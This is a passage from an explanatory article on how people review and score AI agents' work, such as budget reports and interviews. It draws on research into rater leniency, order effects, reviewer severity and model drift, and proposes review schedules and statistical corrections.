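Xiaoye May Wang, Kin Fai Ellick Wong and Jessica Kwong found that raters applied their goals differently to strong and weak performers, inflating some ratings and deflating others (summarised in HKUST, 2010). Statistical corrections for severity that subtract a fixed amount from each of a reviewer's scores would not remove this distortion.

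If motives matter, ratings should be higher when pay or promotion depends on them. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies that varied what raters believed their scores were for. Ratings meant for decisions such as pay were 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings meant for research or staff development, or 0.32 after correcting for the unreliability of ratings. With a gap of 0.25, about 60% of staff rated for pay would reach a score that half would reach if rated for research or development.

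The gap was larger when the consequences were real:

| Ratings compared | Corrected gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| In workplaces | 0.41 |
| In laboratories | 0.09 |
| By people rating in their own organisations | 0.50 |
| By students | 0.22 |
| Of subordinates by their bosses | 0.40 |
| Of bosses by their subordinates | 0.09 |

Some of these figures come from only six or eight studies, and the three comparisons probably overlap, since students do much of the rating in laboratories. The effect also varied so much between studies that in some settings it may be zero or reversed. Jawahar and Williams found a gap of 0.34 on ordinary rating scales and only 0.03 on scales that tie points to examples of behaviour, but this is weak evidence for such scales because it rests on two studies.

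### Which motives survive when the subordinate is an AI

*Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* divides supervisors' motives into those that serve the employee and those that serve the rater. Most of the motives that serve the employee don't apply to an agent, though the finance manager may still score it leniently to spare the colleague who set it up.

A manager rating an agent still has self-interested reasons to score it generously, and some of these may grow stronger. She may be committed to an agent she championed, and she may have to redo whatever she rejects. If each rejected report takes her half an hour to redo, rejecting all 20 faulty ones adds ten hours of work, while signing them takes almost no time. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers rejected fewer figures if they had to correct the ones they rejected.

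Adoption targets could do more damage. Suppose the company judges managers against a target that 95% of the agent's reports go out without a person redoing them. The finance manager must then sign 190 of the 200 reports, although only 180 are sound. Even if she identifies every faulty report, she has to sign ten of them to meet the target. The company could avoid this by counting a report towards the target only if someone else has checked it, or by waiting to set a target until it knows the error rate.

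Some reviewers also have a reason to score agents harshly. An analyst who expects the agent to take over his job may treat a clumsy sentence as a serious fault. If he gives a report a 4 for that reason and the manager gives it an 8 to justify buying the agent, the average of 6 looks balanced but isn't evidence of the report's quality.

Jawahar and Williams pooled studies of how people rate other people, so their 0.32 is not an estimate for ratings of agents. A company could get its own estimate by giving the same 40 reports, with known errors, to two randomly chosen groups of managers and telling only one group that approvals count towards an adoption target. If that group approves more faulty reports, the target is the likely reason.

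### Are people polite to computers?

A reviewer might also be lenient out of habit, treating an agent as politely as she would a person. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested this in two experiments of 30 people each. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance on that same computer, on an identical one elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings, much as people do when an interviewer asks about himself. The result held whether the computer used text or a voice.

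Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text version with 132 people, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines.)

| | Rated on the same computer | Rated on a different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (20 people in these two groups) | 5.6 | 4.5 |
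| Replication (132 people) | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, very large for such a subtle difference in procedure. The replication is large enough to rule out a gap of more than about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is new to them. She also mentions the possibility that participants now assume all computers are connected and were therefore polite on both computers.

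Before the replication, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had already found that people tried harder to please or defer to an interviewer they believed was human than to a computer.

Language models converse far more naturally than those computers did, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for these models because they are still new. The evidence on robots casts doubt on that prediction. *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than they treated humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

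In the most relevant experiment, *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Their wording became less polite over time, though politeness recovered briefly at the start of a second task. Politeness declined faster than in conversations between people, but those conversations came from a separate dataset, so the comparison is rough. It lasted longer when the AI had a human face as its icon.

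Someone can write "please" to an agent and still give it a low score, so none of this shows that people inflate an agent's scores to be polite. If they do, the effect would probably be strongest in the first few conversations and weak by the time the finance manager opens her hundredth report. The company can easily avoid it by collecting scores on a separate form, instead of having the agent ask "How did I do?" at the end of a chat, and by not giving the agent a human face.

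### Comparing agents with each other

Some rating methods leave no room for general leniency because they ask only who is better:

- **Paired comparison:** the reviewer sees two pieces of work at a time and picks the better one.
- **Ranking:** she puts them all in order.
- **Forced distribution:** she must put fixed shares into each grade, such as 20% at the top and 10% at the bottom.
- **Relative percentile:** she places each one between 0 and 100, where 50 is the average of a comparison group.

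For ratings of people, the evidence on accuracy mostly favours comparing them with each other over rating each person separately. Wagner and Goffin (1997), in *Differences in Accuracy of Absolute and Comparative Performance-Appraisal Methods*, showed 80 people videos of four lecturers and had them rate the lecturers a day later using both absolute and comparative methods. Comparative ratings more accurately captured what each lecturer did well and badly (differential accuracy) and the strengths and weaknesses of the group (stereotype accuracy). Absolute ratings had no advantage on any of Cronbach's four components of accuracy. Questions about overall performance produced more accurate overall levels, while questions about specific conduct produced more accurate ratings of strengths and weaknesses.

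Heneman pooled 23 studies from outside the laboratory and found that supervisors' ratings matched measured results more closely when they compared employees with one another. *Is It All Relative?* reviews research from several branches of psychology and also concludes that comparative judgments tend to be more valid.

Raters don't seem to see the advantage. Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues (2024), in *Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS*, had 152 people rate videotaped performances on a relative percentile scale and on a scale anchored in behaviour. The percentile scale curbed leniency better, but the raters thought the anchored scale was more accurate and fairer. The 208 people surveyed for *Absolute vs Relative Performance Rating Formats (2007)*, and another 393 surveyed later, also considered absolute formats fairer. Employers have to take that seriously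 because staff who find the system unfair may resent it or leave. Agents won't, so one of the main objections to comparison doesn't apply to them.

Comparison also suits decisions that are inherently relative. *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance (2016)* attributes a "delusion of absolute performance" to appraisal researchers, borrowing the phrase from a critique of books about business success. A company can improve and still lose ground if its competitors improve faster. Likewise, if the share of the finance agent's reports that are sound rises from 90% to 92% while a rival at the same price reaches 97%, the company should consider switching, even if the manager is pleased with the progress.

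Comparing every pair is slow, though. Ten reports make 45 pairs, but 200 make 19,900, which would take over 330 hours at a minute per pair. Comparison is practical for choosing between a few agents on a sample of work, but not for checking a month's reports.

### When both agents fail

Suppose two agents report on the same department, and the manager scores how well the evidence supports their explanations, using the anchored scale from 1 to 9 with a pass mark of 7. Agent A blames an overspend on an invoice that doesn't exist, which scores 1. Agent B cites a real invoice from the wrong supplier, which scores 3.

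| Method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Loses | Wins |
| Ranking | Second | First |
| Relative percentile (compared with each other) | Below 50 | Above 50 |
| Absolute score | 1 (fails) | 3 (fails) |

The first three rows would look the same if A deserved an 8 and B a 9. Repeating the comparison doesn't help, because B could win in all 100 departments without producing one report that the company should send out. A director who hears that B "won every comparison" may well let it work without anyone signing off on its reports.

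Forced distributions have a related fault. Suppose the manager must reject the worst 10% of 200 reports each month, and she ranks them perfectly. If 4 reports are faulty, she has to reject 16 sound ones to fill the quota of 20. If 40 are faulty, she has to approve 20 of them.

The company can keep the benefits of comparison by adding a report that only just meets the standard. If the reviewer judges both A and B to be worse than that report, neither is good enough, and the reviewer hasn't had to decide what a 7 means. Someone has to choose the added report carefully, because it sets the standard. Facts such as whether an invoice exists are simpler to look up. In the experiments that favoured comparison, people judged lecturers and employees, whose work can't be checked against a ledger, so the advantage is probably smaller for the parts of a budget report that have a right answer.

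### When a high average is correct

A high average score can be correct. If 180 of an agent's 200 reports are sound and deserve a 9 out of 9, and the 20 faulty ones deserve a 3, the right average is 8.4. If a new version of the agent writes only 4 faulty reports out of 200, the right average is about 8.9, and nearly all the scores should be identical. A director who suspects the manager of leniency and tells her to bring her average down to 6 would force her to mark down good work.

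The director can learn more by checking 30 randomly chosen reports that received a 9. If several contain serious errors, the manager is lenient or is missing errors. If none do, the high scores are mostly deserved, although with a sample of only 30, up to about 10% of all the reports that received a 9 could still contain serious errors.

In the same example, a manager who can't tell whether a report is sound should lean towards 8.4, the score this agent's reports deserve on average. Central tendency is a mistake here because it pulls scores towards 5, the middle of the scale, and almost none of the reports deserve a score close to that. Cronbach's argument that a judge with weak evidence should treat cases as nearly alike therefore doesn't justify giving middling scores.

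### A pass mark instead of a scale

For routine approval, the manager only needs to know whether to sign the report or have someone check it fully, so she doesn't need a score out of 9. She can decide by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a serious error costs $2,000 to fix once a department has acted on it, and a full check costs $50 and always finds the error. A full check is then worth paying for whenever the chance of a serious error is above 2.5% ($50 ÷ $2,000).

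Comparing the cost of a full check with the cost of a missed error can call for more checking than a reviewer would expect. If a check costs $50 and an error costs $2,000, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. When 10% of the agent's reports are faulty and the manager catches 60% of those, a report that looks clean to her still has about a 4% chance of being faulty, so she should send it for a full check. Checking all 188 clean-looking reports in a month costs $9,400 and prevents eight errors that would have cost $16,000. If only 2% of reports are faulty, the chance falls to about 0.8%, and she can sign without a full check. She doesn't have to decide whether the report is a 7 or an 8 in either case, though a scale is still useful for comparing agents or deciding what to improve.

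But a pass mark doesn't remove the motives for leniency. Jawahar and Williams expected managers to be more lenient when they made a decision directly than when they gave a rating. The gap was about the same for both (0.32 and 0.34), though only three studies measured decisions. A manager who dreads redoing a report can sign it as easily as give it an undeserved 8, so someone who won't have to do the extra work should set the pass mark.

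The company can also have a colleague of the manager judge 20 of the reports in confidence, with nothing depending on his verdicts. Jawahar and Williams recommend such separate ratings to researchers who need honest scores, but warn that collecting ratings "for research" and then using them for decisions is dishonest and would work only once. If the manager signed 18 of the 20 reports and the colleague would have signed only 14, they can look up the disputed reports in the ledger.

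## Judging an agent over weeks and versions

The finance manager signs or rejects one report at a time, but every quarter she has to decide whether to renew the agent's contract. By then she has handled about 600 reports and remembers only a few. If the vendor replaced the model in February, January's reports are weak evidence about the agent she would be renewing, so the usual warning against giving the latest work too much weight may not apply.

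### How people judge a whole period

People can update a running impression after each piece of work and forget the details, or they can wait until someone asks and judge from what they remember. Which they do may depend on why they are watching. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy* (1989), raters who appraised performance only as a side task were more accurate after a long delay than raters who had nothing else to do. The paper suggests that the two groups differed in whether they judged as they watched or later from memory.

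Later work can change how people remember earlier work. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched an average lecture followed by either two good ones or two poor ones. When they rated the lectures after a delay, those who had seen the good ones rated the average lecture higher than those who had seen the poor ones. So if the finance agent does well in March, the manager may remember its January reports as better than they were and miss its improvement.

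Comparison can have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance*, people rated an average lecture higher after poor lectures than after good ones, though the effect was weak when they rated the lecture a day later. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, warn that the standard design of such experiments is flawed and allows more than one interpretation of the results.

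Rating from memory isn't always worse. *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* compared ratings of lecturers made immediately with ratings made the next day. The next-day ratings showed more halo but were more accurate. The samples were small, though, and a one-day delay is much shorter than the quarter a manager may have to recall.

### When first impressions win and when the latest work does

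In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of how the order of evidence affects a judgment. In a simplified version, a person's opinion moves part of the way towards each new piece of evidence:

new opinion = old opinion + *w* × (new evidence − old opinion)

Let *w* be the weight a manager gives the newest piece of evidence when she updates her opinion of an agent. If *w* is 1/*n* for the *n*th piece, her opinion is a plain average and order makes no difference. If she updates once a week and *w* stays at 0.2, then after twelve weeks the last week makes up 20% of her opinion and the first week less than 2%, whereas in a plain average each would make up about 8%. If *w* shrinks faster than 1/*n*, perhaps because she feels she has made up her mind, the first weeks count most.

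Highhouse and Gallo (1997), in *Order Effects in Personnel Decision-Making*, used the model to predict that the latest work would count most when raters watch someone perform job tasks. They had 117 students watch a candidate do well in one role-play and badly in another. The later role-play counted more, whether the students gave ratings after each one or only at the end. Youtz and Ilgen (1986), in *The Impact of Performance Consistency and Performance Level*, describe two earlier studies in which performance that improved also received better ratings.

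Dirk Steiner and Jeffrey Rain (1989) found that timing mattered too, according to Rosales, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2021), in *Influence of measurement type and the moment of occurrence*. When raters saw several samples of an employee's work in one session, ending on a good sample affected their ratings but ending on a poor one did not. When they saw the samples on consecutive days, ending on a poor sample did affect them. (Elsewhere in the same article, Rosales and colleagues say that the single session produced no recency effect.)

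In their own experiment, Rosales and colleagues found that first impressions affected ratings more than later ones. They gave 146 students a booklet describing five working days of an office employee, two of them bad. The students rated his work 4.7 out of 7 when the bad days came first and 5.4 when they came in the middle or at the end. Three experts had agreed on a rating of 4.93. The bad start did not make the students' ratings of his work less accurate, and it made their ratings of his helpfulness towards colleagues more accurate than a bad ending did. The students generally rated his helpfulness too high, and a bad first impression partly corrected that.

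These results tentatively suggest that the latest work counts more when people see a few rich episodes, especially on separate days, and that first impressions count more when people see a lot of similar material in one sitting. A manager who reads some reports every week is closer to the first case, while one who reads the whole quarter's log in an afternoon is closer to the second. Her first impression may come from whatever she reads first, even if it isn't the agent's earliest work. In the thesis *Presentation and Chronological Order Effects in Memory and Judgments*, people read 12 episodes about a student, and the ones they read early had more influence. If the manager starts with the newest report, a first-impression effect would therefore favour the latest work.

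A manager who scores each report immediately doesn't have to rely on memory, but the order of the reports still affects her scores. *Save the last dance for me* found that scores in the Eurovision Song Contest rose with a performer's position in the running order, even when judges scored each song straight away. Figure skating scores also rose with position. According to *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (2014), judges score good performances lower, and poor ones higher, at the beginning of a series than at the end. One explanation is that they avoid extreme scores until they know the range. If the manager does this with a new agent, a good agent will seem to improve over its first weeks and a poor one will seem to get worse, even if neither has changed.

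### How opinions of an AI change

Early errors seem to damage trust most among people who can recognise them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people who knew the subject had low trust in a system from the start if they saw its mistakes first, and their trust stayed low. Those who saw correct answers first started with high trust, which fell as the mistakes appeared. First impressions made no difference to novices' trust. That may be why, in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, early errors had little effect on how well online workers judged later figures. The finance manager knows her subject, so a bad first week could reduce her trust in the agent more than it would a newcomer's.

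Later errors matter as well. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust grew as people saw a system perform accurately, but dropped on the next case after relying on it had backfired. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people worked with a robot that sometimes failed. A severe failure reduced trust more if it followed a mild one, whereas ratings of the robot's intelligence seemed to depend only on the latest failure. On a review form, ratings of an agent's capability may therefore be more prone to recency bias than ratings of the reviewer's trust in it.

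People often don't change their opinion of an AI after seeing how it performed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed their experiment on how expectations of an AI carry over between tasks. After each answer, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right in future. In 67.3% of 7,200 trials, the estimate didn't change. When people did change their estimates, they changed them by about the right amount (a slope of 0.95, where 1 matches the statistical benchmark), so the unchanged estimates help to explain why people had seemed to learn so slowly. But the slope leaves out the trials with no change, so it doesn't show that people learn well. Some people may also have changed their minds by too little to bother reporting.

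The more an outcome differed from what people expected, the more likely they were to change their estimate. A manager could therefore ignore a slow decline, in which the agent makes one or two more errors each month, then overreact to a single absurd mistake. An update may not prompt her to reconsider either. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures.

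### When old evidence should count for less

Whether it is a mistake to give recent work more weight depends on the decision. An annual bonus pays an employee for the whole year, so work done in January should count as much as work done in December. A manager who renews an agent's contract is buying its future work. If the agent hasn't changed, its work from every month is equally good evidence of how it will perform. If it has changed, its older work should count for less.

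Suppose the manager scores reports on a scale from 1 to 9 and reviews a sample to estimate the agent's average quality. Three numbers determine how long that estimate stays useful:

- *P* is the variance of the error in the estimate on the day she makes it.
- *q* is the variance that each week of unpredictable change adds.
- *D* is the smallest change that would matter to her.

After *s* weeks, the variance of her error is *P* + *qs*, which reaches *D*² when *s* = (*D*² − *P*) ÷ *q*. With *D* = 0.5, *P* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.04, that takes (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ 0.04 = 5 weeks.

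Five weeks is a generous limit because by then, if the errors follow a bell curve, the agent's true quality has about a one-in-three chance of being more than half a point away from her estimate. To keep that chance below 5%, she would need a new estimate within three days. Reviewing more reports at a time would reduce *P* and let her wait longer between estimates. If *P* is larger than *D*², the sample was too small to be useful even on the first day.

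The same numbers show how much an old estimate should count once she has a new one of equal precision.

| Age of the old estimate | Its proper weight if the agent hasn't changed | Its proper weight if *q* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 36% |
| 5 weeks | 50% | 17% |
| 12 weeks | 50% | 9% |

A manager who gives a three-month-old estimate a weight of 9% would be making a serious recency error in the case shown in the middle column, but no error in the case shown in the last column.

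Counting errors can help her tell which column applies. If a program that compares reports with the ledger finds 30 faulty reports out of 200 in January and 10 out of 200 in March, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with a constant error rate of 10% the two counts would typically differ by about six. Probably either the agent improved or the work got easier. If the counts were 23 and 17, she would have no reason to think the agent did better in March.

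### Five months of one interviewing agent

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly such estimates go out of date. It studies Zara, an agent that conducts tens of thousands of video interviews a week with job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm's reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks, and scored them on nine qualities, including delays, interruptions and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the scores into one index.

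A change of reviewers lowered the agent's later scores and may have hidden an improvement. The trend in the raw scores was practically zero, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the interviews, which lowered the average by about 0.34 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.79).

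After adjusting for who scored what, Zhang and Esposito found that the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August. A's scores alone also rose, by 0.12 a month, so the finding doesn't depend on the adjustment. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%.

Subtracting one number from all of B's scores would not have made them match A's, because the gap between the reviewers varied by category. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on delays but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often than A. The reviewers mostly disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed about events such as a frozen picture.

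The index also failed to reflect a rise in critical failures, such as sound and picture drifting badly apart. Around a major update on 12 April, the rate of these failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, while the index rose by 0.20. A company that looked only at the index would have concluded that the update was a success. The failure rate peaked at 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5% in August.

To estimate how long a review stays useful, Zhang and Esposito measured how much the index moved between batches when the firm had logged no update to the live agent. It typically moved 0.086 standard deviations a week, so *q* is 0.086², or about 0.0074. They took *D* to be 0.20, the change around the April update, and their forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003. By this estimate, a review stays useful for (*D*² − *P*) ÷ *q* = (0.04 − 0.003) ÷ 0.0074, or about five weeks.

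The true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches aren't enough to measure drift precisely. The index also moved in a few steps rather than steadily, and the largest step came in late May with no logged update to explain it. Without that step and the updates, there is no clear sign of drift, so the five-week estimate depends heavily on that step. The firm may have changed a setting outside its code records, the vendor may have altered the model without changing its name, or different people may have applied. The share of interviews for software jobs, for example, rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

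The study covers one firm and three reviewers, one of whom scored only 47 of the live interviews. If reviewers A and B had both gradually scored more generously, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't. That is less likely to be the full explanation because support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems. But the study can't show that the reviews caused the improvement, because the firm reviewed the agent throughout and had nothing to compare it with.

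The finance manager shouldn't adopt five weeks as a rule, but how the jump happened matters to her. A company that reviews its agent only after announced updates would have missed the jump, which was the largest change in this agent.

### Diaries and automatic logs

The traditional remedy for recency bias is a diary in which a supervisor notes examples of an employee's work as they happen. Angelo DeNisi describes his research on diaries in *A cognitive approach to performance appraisal*. In the laboratory, DeNisi, Tina Robbins and Thomas Cafferty (1989) found that diaries helped raters recall and rate performance, particularly when they organised their notes by person. DeNisi and Lawrence Peters (1996) then tested structured diaries with working supervisors, along with structured recall, a guided exercise in remembering examples before rating. Supervisors who had this help remembered more,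 gave lower ratings and distinguished more clearly between employees and between each employee's strengths and weaknesses.

The workplace studies had no true scores, so they can't show whether these ratings were also more accurate. Other diary studies found higher ratings. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels*, raters who kept diaries of a teacher's performance gave higher final ratings than raters who filled in weekly scales, and raters who used neither gave the lowest. Diaries may have made the ratings more accurate, as the thesis suggests, but leniency would produce the same pattern.

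*Recency Effect in College Student Course Evaluations* (Dickey and Pearson, 2005) followed 113 students in four classes with the same instructor. The two classes that kept weekly diaries rated his teaching at about 38 out of 40, compared with 35 in a class without diaries. But the fourth class also kept no diaries and gave him 38. Unlike the other three, it had not filled in the rating form at the start of term, so the early form may have affected the ratings as much as the diaries.

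An agent's log already contains much of what a diary would record about its conduct, so the manager doesn't have to remember which invoices it opened in January. But the log doesn't show whether an explanation was right, what a department head complained about on the phone, or whether the vendor changed the model without telling anyone. Even with a complete log, she can still give recent work too much weight if she looks up only the reports she remembers.

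She can adapt structured recall to avoid this. Before giving an overall verdict, she draws ten reports at random from each month and reviews her findings from checking them. A short diary is still useful for recording what isn't in the log. Each entry needs the date, the agent's version, the score with its reason, and any change in the instructions or the kind of work.

Her own standards may also have changed. To find out, a colleague can remove the dates from ten of January's reports and mix them into the March reports she is scoring. If she now gives them half a point more than she did in January, half a point of any apparent improvement is probably due to her more lenient scoring.

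### A review calendar

The manager should review the agent when it changes, and also at regular intervals in case it changes without notice. A calendar for the finance agent could look like this:

| When | What to review |
|---|---|
| Before switching to a new version | The old and new versions' work on the same 40 past tasks, with known answers |
| In the two weeks after the switch | 30 randomly chosen new reports, read closely |
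| Every four or five weeks without a switch | Another 30 random reports |
| When complaints or detected errors jump | Reports from just before and just after the jump |
| Before renewing the contract | All results since the last change, separately for each kind of report |

Testing a version before release can prevent harm, though a rubric alone may not be enough. micro1 also had reviewers score trial versions of its agent. In one trial channel, their average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the nine detailed scores barely moved. The problem never reached real applicants. The manager should therefore give each version an overall score after she fills in the rubric.

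A manager should not change the reviewer or the rubric in the same month as the agent, because she couldn't tell which change had moved the scores. If a new reviewer has to start, the old one should keep scoring some of the same work for a while so the company can measure how much stricter or more lenient the new one is.

The right interval between regular reviews depends on cost as well as drift. If a review costs *c*, drift adds *q* to the variance of the company's estimate each week, and each unit of variance costs the company *κ* a week, then reviewing every *h* weeks costs about *c*/*h* + *κqh*/2 a week. This ignores the error in each fresh estimate. Zhang and Esposito show that the cheapest interval is √(2*c*/(*κq*)), which is about four and a half weeks when *c* = $400, *κ* = $1,000 and *q* = 0.04. If *q* were a quarter as large, the interval would be about nine weeks.

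The manager won't know *q* at first. She can start by reviewing the agent every four or five weeks and lengthen the interval if several reviews in a row find no change larger than chance would produce. After an unexplained jump, she should shorten the interval again and ask the vendor what changed.

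## Combining and training reviewers

Suppose the finance manager scores a budget report 7 for its explanations and a colleague gives them a 4. The colleague may have noticed an error that the manager missed, may think a wrong citation matters more, or may score everything lower. The company can average their scores, correct for each reviewer's severity, or train them both to apply the same standard.

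### How much of a rating comes from the reviewer

Ratings of employees often depend more on the rater than on the person rated. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two sets of ratings of managers. Each manager received ratings on three dimensions from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and himself.

| Source of the differences between ratings | First set (2,350 managers) | Second set (2,142 managers) |
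|---|---|---|
| The rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

A rater's own tendencies are the patterns found across all of that person's ratings but not in anyone else's, so they include both leniency and halo. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found something similar in supervisors' ratings. Differences related to the rater accounted for more than 49% of the variation, and employees' general performance for more than 27%.

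Another way to measure this is interrater reliability, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same employees. Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt pooled earlier studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) and estimated it at 0.52 for supervisors' overall ratings. At that correlation, if one supervisor places an employee in the top half, there is about a 67% chance that another will too. Each rater's own ratings were more consistent with one another than with a different rater's.

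Critics later argued that 0.52 was too low. Shen (2014) replied that the figure, based on 40 studies and 14,650 people, was open to testing like any other finding. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) has since estimated it at 0.65 from 132 samples. Reliability was 0.57 for managers' jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, and the paper advises against using a single average for all jobs. A company that wants to know how well its reviewers agree about an agent should measure that agreement on its own reports.

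### Mistakes or different points of view

Frank Schmidt and his colleagues treated all disagreement between raters as error. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected in 2000 that two supervisors may both be right because they see different parts of an employee's work. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who sees an employee with clients and another who sees him managing logistics. They calculate that if even a moderate share of the disagreement is legitimate, the reliability of ratings is considerably higher than 0.52. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* makes a similar case about differences between ratings from bosses, peers and subordinates.

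Some evidence supports Murphy and DeShon. Jackson and colleagues cite studies in fields such as healthcare where two raters watch the same person at the same time, with a provisional reliability estimate of around 0.8. Those raters may also have had clearer standards, so seeing the same work may not explain the whole increase. Trained raters also make mistakes even under standardised conditions, so some of the disagreement must be error.

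With agents, the company can give both reviewers the same report, trace and invoices, which removes one legitimate reason for disagreement, but the reviewers may still value different things. An accountant might mark a report down because one explanation lacks evidence, while a department head marks it up because it is easy to follow. The company should keep those two scores separate. Adler and colleagues make the same point about pooling ratings from people in different roles. Averaging makes sense when reviewers judge the same quality by the same standard.

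### What averaging removes

If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's scores and reviewers' errors are independent, the average of *n* reviewers has a reliability of

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

At *r* = 0.52, the reliability of the combined rating rises to about 0.76 with three reviewers (1.56 ÷ 2.04) and about 0.84 with five (2.6 ÷ 3.08), so the first extra reviewers help the most.

Shared bias is an error that most reviewers make in the same direction, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. Suppose 32% of the variation in each reviewer's scores comes from the true quality of the reports, 20% from a liking for polish that all the reviewers share, and 48% from that reviewer's own errors. Any two reviewers' scores would then correlate at 0.52, the sum of the shares from quality and polish.

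| Number of reviewers | Reliability of their average | Share of the variation that reflects true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 61% |

The average scores from two groups of a hundred reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but nearly two-fifths of the variation in those averages would still come from polish. The company can't tell from agreement alone which column it is looking at. It needs true scores or planted errors.

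Finding errors works much the same way. If each reviewer finds 60% of faulty reports and their misses are independent, two reviewers find 84% and three find 94%. But suppose 30% of the faulty reports have faults that nobody thinks to look for, like the deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test. Each reviewer must then be finding about 86% of the other faulty reports, so a second reviewer raises the total only from 60% to 69%, and no number of reviewers can raise it above 70%. Someone with different training, or a program that checks for missing explanations, would help more than a third accountant.

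Averaging can also hide an error that one reviewer found. Suppose one reviewer opens the invoice, sees the wrong supplier and gives the explanations a 3. Two others don't open it and each give them a 9. The average is 7, which passes. A documented error should override the average.

Reviewers' time can be better spent reading more reports than reading each report several times. Suppose the company has time for 150 readings a month and wants to know how good the agent is overall. With a reliability of 0.52, reading 50 reports three times each gives an estimate with about twice the error variance of reading 150 reports once (0.0136 against 0.0067, in units where one score has a variance of 1). The company learns more about the agent from new reports than from rereading the same ones. Second readings are more useful when a decision depends on one report, such as a budget for a large project.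 This calculation treats each reviewer's errors as independent from one report to the next, so it leaves out severity.

### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

Examination boards have long had to compare candidates whose essays went to different markers. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. It estimates the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each reviewer at the same time:

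log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that the reviewer gives score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that she gives the score one point lower.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the piece of work.
- δ (delta) is how hard it is to score well on this dimension. For example, reports may earn high scores for clarity more easily than for well-supported explanations.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the reviewer.
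- τₖ (tau) is how hard it is to get from the lower of the two scores to the higher one. The step from 8 to 9 may be harder than the step from 5 to 6.

When the right-hand side is zero, the reviewer is equally likely to give either score. If a reviewer one unit stricter scores the same work, the odds of the higher score fall to 0.37 to 1 (e⁻¹), so she picks it about 27% of the time. A computer searches for the values of θ, δ, ρ and τ that best fit all the scores. Working with odds instead of adding or subtracting points avoids the problem that a lenient reviewer can't raise a 9 on a nine-point scale.

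Correcting for how strict each reviewer is can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each agent writes 100 difficult project budgets, and two reviewers approve or reject them. The strict reviewer happens to get most of agent A's budgets, and the lenient one gets most of agent B's.

| | Lenient reviewer approves | Strict reviewer approves | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 44 of 100 |
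| Agent B | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 56 of 100 |

B seems better by 12 points, but each reviewer approves a larger share of A's reports. For simplicity, we assume that all reports by the same agent are equally good. There is only one dimension and one step, from "reject" to "approve", so we can set δ and τ to zero.

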